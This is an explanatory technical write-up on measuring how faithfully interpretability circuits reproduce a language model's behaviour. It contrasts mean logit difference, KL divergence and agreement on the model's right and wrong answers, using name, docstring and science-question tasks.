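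Pooling hides much more on the name task, because GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of Zhang and colleagues' 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of the pooled prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

### Two prompts with the same average

Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are +4 and −1, so it gets the first right and the second wrong, and its mean margin is 1.5. Circuit A has a margin of 1.5 on both prompts, and circuit B has margins of +0.1 and −0.1. In the table, the two leading candidates share all the probability, and the loss is the average next-token loss when the right answer comes next.

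| | Margins | Mean logit difference recovered | Choice agreement | Average KL | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | +4, −1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.67 |
| Circuit A | +1.5, +1.5 | 100% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Circuit B | +0.1, −0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Circuit A recovers the model's full mean logit difference. It gives the same answer as the model on every prompt the model gets right (100% correct agreement), but it gives the right answer on every prompt the model gets wrong (0% error agreement).

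The KL divergence reveals this failure. Circuit A's KL is 0.14 nats on the first prompt and 0.72 on the second, an average of 0.43. A circuit that gave both candidates equal probability on every prompt would average 0.36, so by this measure it would be closer to the model than circuit A is.

Circuit A scores well on average loss because it gives the right answer more probability than the model does. If the baseline were the loss of an even guess, 0.69, circuit A would recover about 1,800% of the loss. Comparing losses prompt by prompt, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did for induction heads, would count the 1.11-nat drop in loss on the second prompt as an error.

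The equivalence test from Shi and colleagues would also miss the failure. It checks whether the circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often. On an equal mix of these two kinds of prompt, the model has the larger margin half the time and circuit A the other half, so circuit A would pass. But all four circuits from trained models that Shi and colleagues tested failed it, including those for names, years and docstrings.

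### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues tested circuits for names in GPT-2 small and for docstrings in the four-layer model. They also used six settings from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, including multiple-choice science questions for Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, and subtraction for Llama only. They left out the year task because GPT-2 small's most probable answer is always valid on it.

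For names and docstrings, they compared the hand-made circuits with circuits found by ACDC and EAP-IG. For names, they also included Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. All three methods minimised the KL divergence from the full model over the whole vocabulary. The next table gives results under mean ablation. Its third column is the baseline-corrected score with the mean margin as its target.

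| Task | Circuit | Mean margin recovered | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 26 hand-picked heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Names | ACDC, 402 edges | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Names | EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Names | Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstrings | Eight hand-picked heads | 102% | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstrings | ACDC, 129 edges | 73% | 67.7% | 53.3% |
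| Docstrings | ACDC, 52 edges | 99% | 74.8% | 37.2% |
| Docstrings | EAP-IG, 500 edges | 65% | 65.6% | 69.4% |

Picking one of the two names at random would reproduce half of GPT-2 small's errors. All four name circuits reproduce fewer than half, so they tend to give the right name on the prompts where the model gives the wrong one.

On docstrings, the two circuits that best match the mean margin reproduce the fewest errors, while the EAP-IG circuit, with only 65% of the mean margin, reproduces the most. This pattern does not hold under resample ablation, so it may be due to chance, given only four circuits and one test. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ranks circuits of equal size and reports related reversals. In some of these, a circuit had a higher faithfulness score than a reference built from the known mechanism but reproduced substantially less of the model's behaviour.

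The choice of ablation also affects the agreement scores. When the ablation uses activations from individual three-name prompts, the hand-made name circuit's error agreement rises to 40.6%, but its correct agreement falls to 91.2%. For the hand-made docstring circuit, the same change shrinks the gap between the two scores from 41 points to 8, mainly because correct agreement falls from 77.1% to 47.2%. A small gap can therefore mean that a circuit matches fewer of the model's correct answers, rather than more of its errors.

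### Close calls

A model's errors might just be its least confident answers, which any small disturbance could flip. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt the model got right, matching the gap between the two highest candidate logits to within 0.1 logits.

The hand-made name circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched right answers and 14.8% of the errors, so closeness explains little of its gap. Closeness explains more on the science questions. On the harder set, a Llama circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of all right answers, 46.7% of the matched ones and 54.9% of the errors. But on the easier set, Gemma circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching.

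### Searching with KL

Zhang and colleagues use KL to find circuits and fit the constants for optimal ablation, but they report no KL or loss values for the finished circuits. Their results show that minimising average KL does not guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's errors, but not how closely a circuit's KL on the error prompts would track its error agreement.

Averaging is one likely reason. Errors make up less than 1% of the name prompts, so they have less than 1% of the weight in an average KL. If the KL were 0.72 nats wherever a circuit gave the right name instead of the model's wrong one, as on the second prompt of the example, the circuit could miss every error and add only 0.006 nats to its average. At the threshold of 0.0575 that Conmy and colleagues used, ACDC would delete an edge whose removal added that little.

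Zhang and colleagues repeated the ACDC name search with half of the total KL weight on the model's errors. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on prompts the model gets wrong and fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on prompts it gets right. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave 44.2% and 91.4%, respectively.

The rarity of errors cannot be the whole explanation. Gemma got 38% of the harder science questions in the search set wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched Gemma's answer on 80.3% of the questions Gemma got right and 54.4% of those it got wrong. The benchmark's scores for this setting, taken across all circuit sizes, were close to perfect, with a CPR of 1.00 and a CMD of 0.05.

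### Heads that contribute to the mistakes

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads missing from the hand-made name circuit. They looked for additions that raised error agreement, with penalties for extra size and for losing more than half a point of correct agreement. The search added 63 pairs of a head and a token position.

On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the larger circuit raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement from 99.3% to 98.9%. It reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer right answers, so pooled agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%. Random additions with the same structure gave error agreement of between 17% and 41%. Shifting the original circuit's logits towards the repeated name, by an amount that matched the larger circuit's correct agreement, raised error agreement to only 20.4%. The additions therefore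 do more than make the circuit less accurate. But on a further sample of 5,200 prompts they lowered correct agreement by 0.85 points, more than the limit set for the search.

Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. In one prompt, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, and GPT-2 small wrongly predicts "Courtney". The information about the object changes the S-inhibition heads' output, and the name movers then attend more to the repeated name. The researchers replaced the information in these added heads with information from a sentence about a snack, and the circuit again predicted the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. They do not know which property of the object matters.

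uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had found a similar weakness by measuring KL on each prompt. Many of the name circuit's worst results came from sentences about a kiss or a necklace, and they suspected that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. The two findings could share a cause, since in both cases the object affects the model's prediction through heads that the circuit leaves out. KL needs no record of which answers are right, so it can also find such prompts when the model's choice is correct.

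### Between a logit difference and the full distribution

Choice agreement compares 14 candidate tokens for docstrings and 100 for subtraction, whereas a logit difference compares only two. For names, both compare the same two tokens. Neither measure accounts for tokens outside the chosen set.

It also ignores confidence, which is why circuit B scores 100% while its KL is only slightly better than that of a guess. A real example is the year circuit when its replacement activations come from sentences about other events and centuries. In the ten worst of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's million pairs, the KL was at least 4.9 nats, but the circuit and the model always had the same most probable token. For the year task, Bhaskar and colleagues used a broader measure that compares how the circuit and the model rank all 100 two-digit endings. This measure includes the order of the less likely answers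 but not how much probability each one gets.

Because the score changes only when the top candidate changes, a drop in margin from 4 to 0.1 has no effect, while a drop from 0.1 to −0.1 counts as complete failure. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such a score can hide a component that contributes a lot without pushing the margin past the threshold, and can give all the credit to the one that does. They recommend continuous scores for exploring a model but accept discrete ones for checking a finished circuit. Zhang and colleagues mostly use agreement for checking, but they also used it to choose which heads to add when searching for missing ones.

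Zhang and colleagues conclude that a circuit must reproduce a model's particular errors to explain its behaviour, but that reproducing them is not sufficient. They argue that a circuit cannot help diagnose a failure if it gives the right answer where the model fails. Agreement on a single prompt is weak evidence because, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* points out, a circuit can compute a very different function that happens to have the same value on that prompt, and choice agreement does not even require the same value.

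They recommend reporting both kinds of agreement at several circuit sizes, along with the ablation used and the number of prompts in each group. For tasks with more than two candidates, they also suggest recording how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on prompts the model gets wrong, to distinguish a circuit that makes a different mistake from one that answers correctly.
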